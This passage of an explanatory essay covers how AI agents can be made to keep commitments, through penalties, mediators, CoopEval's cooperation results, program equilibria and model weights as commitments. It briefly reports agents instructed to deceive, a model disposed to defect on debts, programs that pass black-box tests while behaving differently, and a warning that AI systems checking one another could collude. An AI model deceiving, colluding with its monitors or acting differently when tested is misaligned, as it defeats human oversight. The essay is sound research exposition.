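A penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking its promise. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of getting language models to cooperate, uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. Defecting therefore gains a player 1 point, whatever the other player does.

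Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other *F* points. Against a cooperator, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − *F* by defecting. Against a defector, she earns *F* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, since the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is better by *F* − 1 in both cases, so keeping the promise is the better choice if the penalty is above 1 and sure to be paid.

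If the penalty is enforced only with probability *r*, its expected cost is *rF*, so *F* must exceed 1/*r* times the gain from breaking the promise. For the pump, where that gain is 1,000 dollars, the penalty must exceed 2,000 dollars if a court enforces it half the time and 10,000 dollars if a court enforces it a tenth of the time. If the factory has deposited 1,500 dollars and the supplier can reach nothing else, the penalty can be at most 1,500 dollars, and the contract works only if the chance of enforcement is above two-thirds. The chance may be lower than that, since few suppliers would spend 2,000 dollars on lawyers to recover 1,000. *Conditional Recall* (2025) names incomplete terms and costly enforcement as the main weaknesses of legal contracts.

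The penalty also falls on the factory, not the model. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that programs typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, leaving no agent to punish. Ciliberto and colleagues add that imposing legal duties on agents themselves wouldn't give them a reason to care about breaching those duties. So even if Thursday's context mentions it, the penalty works only if the model gives weight to the factory's losses and judges the chance of enforcement correctly. A 3,000-dollar penalty with an even chance of enforcement costs 1,500 dollars on average, enough to make paying the better choice. A model that puts the chance at 30% will expect to lose only 900 dollars and will withhold the payment.

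A penalty can help the supplier even if it doesn't change the model's behavior, because it gives the factory a reason to schedule the payment or to choose a model that pays its debts.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator changes which acts remain. Each player can either act for herself or hand her decision to the mediator, whose complete plan is public. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. One player's payoffs are then:

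| Her choice | Other player delegates | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Delegating to a mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. A player who delegates can't be exploited and can't change her mind afterwards. In the pump sale, a trading platform could be the mediator if it had the authority both to release the pump and to make the payment. *Conditional Recall* notes that a mediator may act in its own interest, so the parties would have to trust the platform.

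### What CoopEval found

Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators and contracts alongside two devices that rely on future dealings. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each model to maximize its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- In a smaller version of the Public Goods game, three players each decide whether to put a single point into the shared pool.
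- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both sell at the lower price, but the seller who set it gets 2 dollars more and the other gets 2 dollars less.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, each model met new partners every round and saw their recent history. One version also included the history of those partners' earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a mediator or a set of payments, and the players voted. The winning proposal took effect, though a contract also needed every player's acceptance. The experimenters ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions.

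They report payoffs instead of cooperation rates, but the rates can be calculated from the payoffs and the rules of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each cooperator adds one point to the pair's total, so the average payoff minus 1 is the share of players who cooperated. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the average payoff equals the average selling price. The overall score is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

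| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public Goods: contributed | Trust Game: invested | Traveler's Dilemma: price | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 9% | 2.19 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 89% | 3.08 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partners' history only | 41% | 17% | 67% | 2.12 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' history | 36% | 10% | 43% | 2.07 | 0.23 |
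| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 81% | 4.00 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 78% | 4.13 | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among players who only want points, provided that further rounds are likely enough where the mechanism depends on them. For the simpler form of reputation, the result holds under a weaker notion of equilibrium. But universal defection is still an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

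Reputation did worst, and more information about partners made it less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A supplier therefore can't assume that a good record will make an agent treat him well.

Contracts beat mediators mainly in the Public Goods game. A mediator that contributes only if all three players delegate can fail because of a single holdout. If each player delegates 80% of the time, all three delegate in only 51% of games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was the best choice but still picked at random, to "stay unpredictable".

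Contracts could also shift points from one player to another. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. In the Public Goods game, Claude earned less on average than it would have if nobody had contributed, although this figure varied widely between runs. Proposals were better in the Public Goods game, where 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. In the Trust Game, where the players have different roles, most models managed the equivalent only 50–67% of the time. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also found that agents bargaining over their own contracts did poorly in asymmetric settings.

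Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones. The overall score rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1.00 under mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. The scores rose because models that handled the mechanisms badly became rare, not because any individual model learned.

The experiment shows that current models can design penalties and respond to them when enforcement is certain and the prompt spells out the payoffs. It doesn't test a penalty that might go unenforced, or one that falls on a company while the model's instructions concern something else.

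### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an act. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player could gain by submitting a different one while the others stay the same. The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If either player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

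The players make their decisions when they submit their code, so neither can wait until the other has cooperated and then defect, as Parfit's hitchhiker can once she reaches the city. The method can support a wide range of outcomes, including bad ones such as mutual defection. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes the supported outcomes as the individually rational ones, which give each player at least what she could secure on her own.

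CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes that if one player writes CliqueBot in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the two programs will defect against each other. DupocBot is less fragile. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. When it plays a copy of itself, it seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate.

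Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, breaks this circle. Let *S* be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. The code guarantees that if *S* has a short enough proof, then *S* is true. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*. A version for proofs of limited length shows that the search succeeds if the limit is large enough, so the two copies cooperate.

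A program's default action when its proof search fails also matters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled an open question by pairing DupocBot with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code gives the other, and the researchers prove that the two must therefore act in opposite ways. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would first need a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and their proof system proves only true statements, so both would cooperate. CupodBot therefore cooperates, and DupocBot exploits it.

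Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this more practical. Another advantage is that simulation treats two programs alike if they behave alike. But the paper shows that simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of randomness.

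All of this assumes that each player can see the program that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection. Their example is black-box testing, in which a program can pass every test and behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. In their experiments, greater transparency increased cooperation. They warn that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

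### Programs written by language models

Language models let researchers test these ideas with programs they didn't write by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether models could understand such code. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly in 88% of cases when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and in 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

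Kimi K2 then wrote Python programs that played ten-round games against each other. After each game, each side could see the other's last program and write a new one. Some agents aimed only to maximize their score, some were also told to avoid deception, and others were told to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents, and every type scored best against the agents that avoided deception.

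The programs used the opponent's code most in the first game, and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple rules similar to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. This suggests that much of the cooperation came from repetition within each game and not from programs verifying one another as Tennenholtz imagined. When the experimenters simulated competition between the three types, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximizers always took over.

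Each program was binding for only ten rounds, because the model could then replace it. During those rounds, though, it would have bound the player to any mistakes in the program as well as to the plan. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had newer models describe a strategy in words and then translate it into code that chose actions based on the history of play. The experimenters discarded code that didn't run but deliberately kept code with faulty strategic logic. A factory that submits a payment program should test it for such faults first, since there will be no later call in which to catch them.

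### Whose commitment the weights carry

Duclaux and colleagues say that model weights, company bylaws and constitutions can all serve as programs in this theory. Weights bind Thursday's call because the call can't alter them. This is true whether training has disposed the model to pay its debts or to defect, as with Kimi K2.6.

But the weights don't bind the people who control them. The developer can retrain or retire the model between Monday and Thursday. The factory can switch to another model, rewrite the instructions, or repeat the call until it gets the answer it wants. If the model pays with probability 0.99, a factory that reruns the call up to 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a refusal.

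A trained disposition to pay debts therefore reflects the developer's commitment, if anyone's. The developer decided how its models should treat promises in general for reasons of its own, such as its reputation with customers, and it has promised this supplier nothing. In one respect it is a good guarantor by Schelling's standard, because it is hard to reach. No large AI company will retrain a model to help one factory escape a bill. But the factory doesn't need the developer's help, since it can stop using the model.

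If the weights are openly published, the developer can't replace the factory's copy, but the factory can retrain it. To reassure the supplier, the factory could run the model on hardware that reports which software it has loaded, a technique called remote attestation. Ciliberto and colleagues use it to let both parties check the Airlock. The report would have to cover the weights, the instructions and the surrounding program, and the factory would have to be unable to change any of them before Thursday. The supplier could then run the same system himself and count how often it pays, though only on the delivery notices he thought to try. For a single pump, putting the 1,000 dollars in escrow would be much easier.
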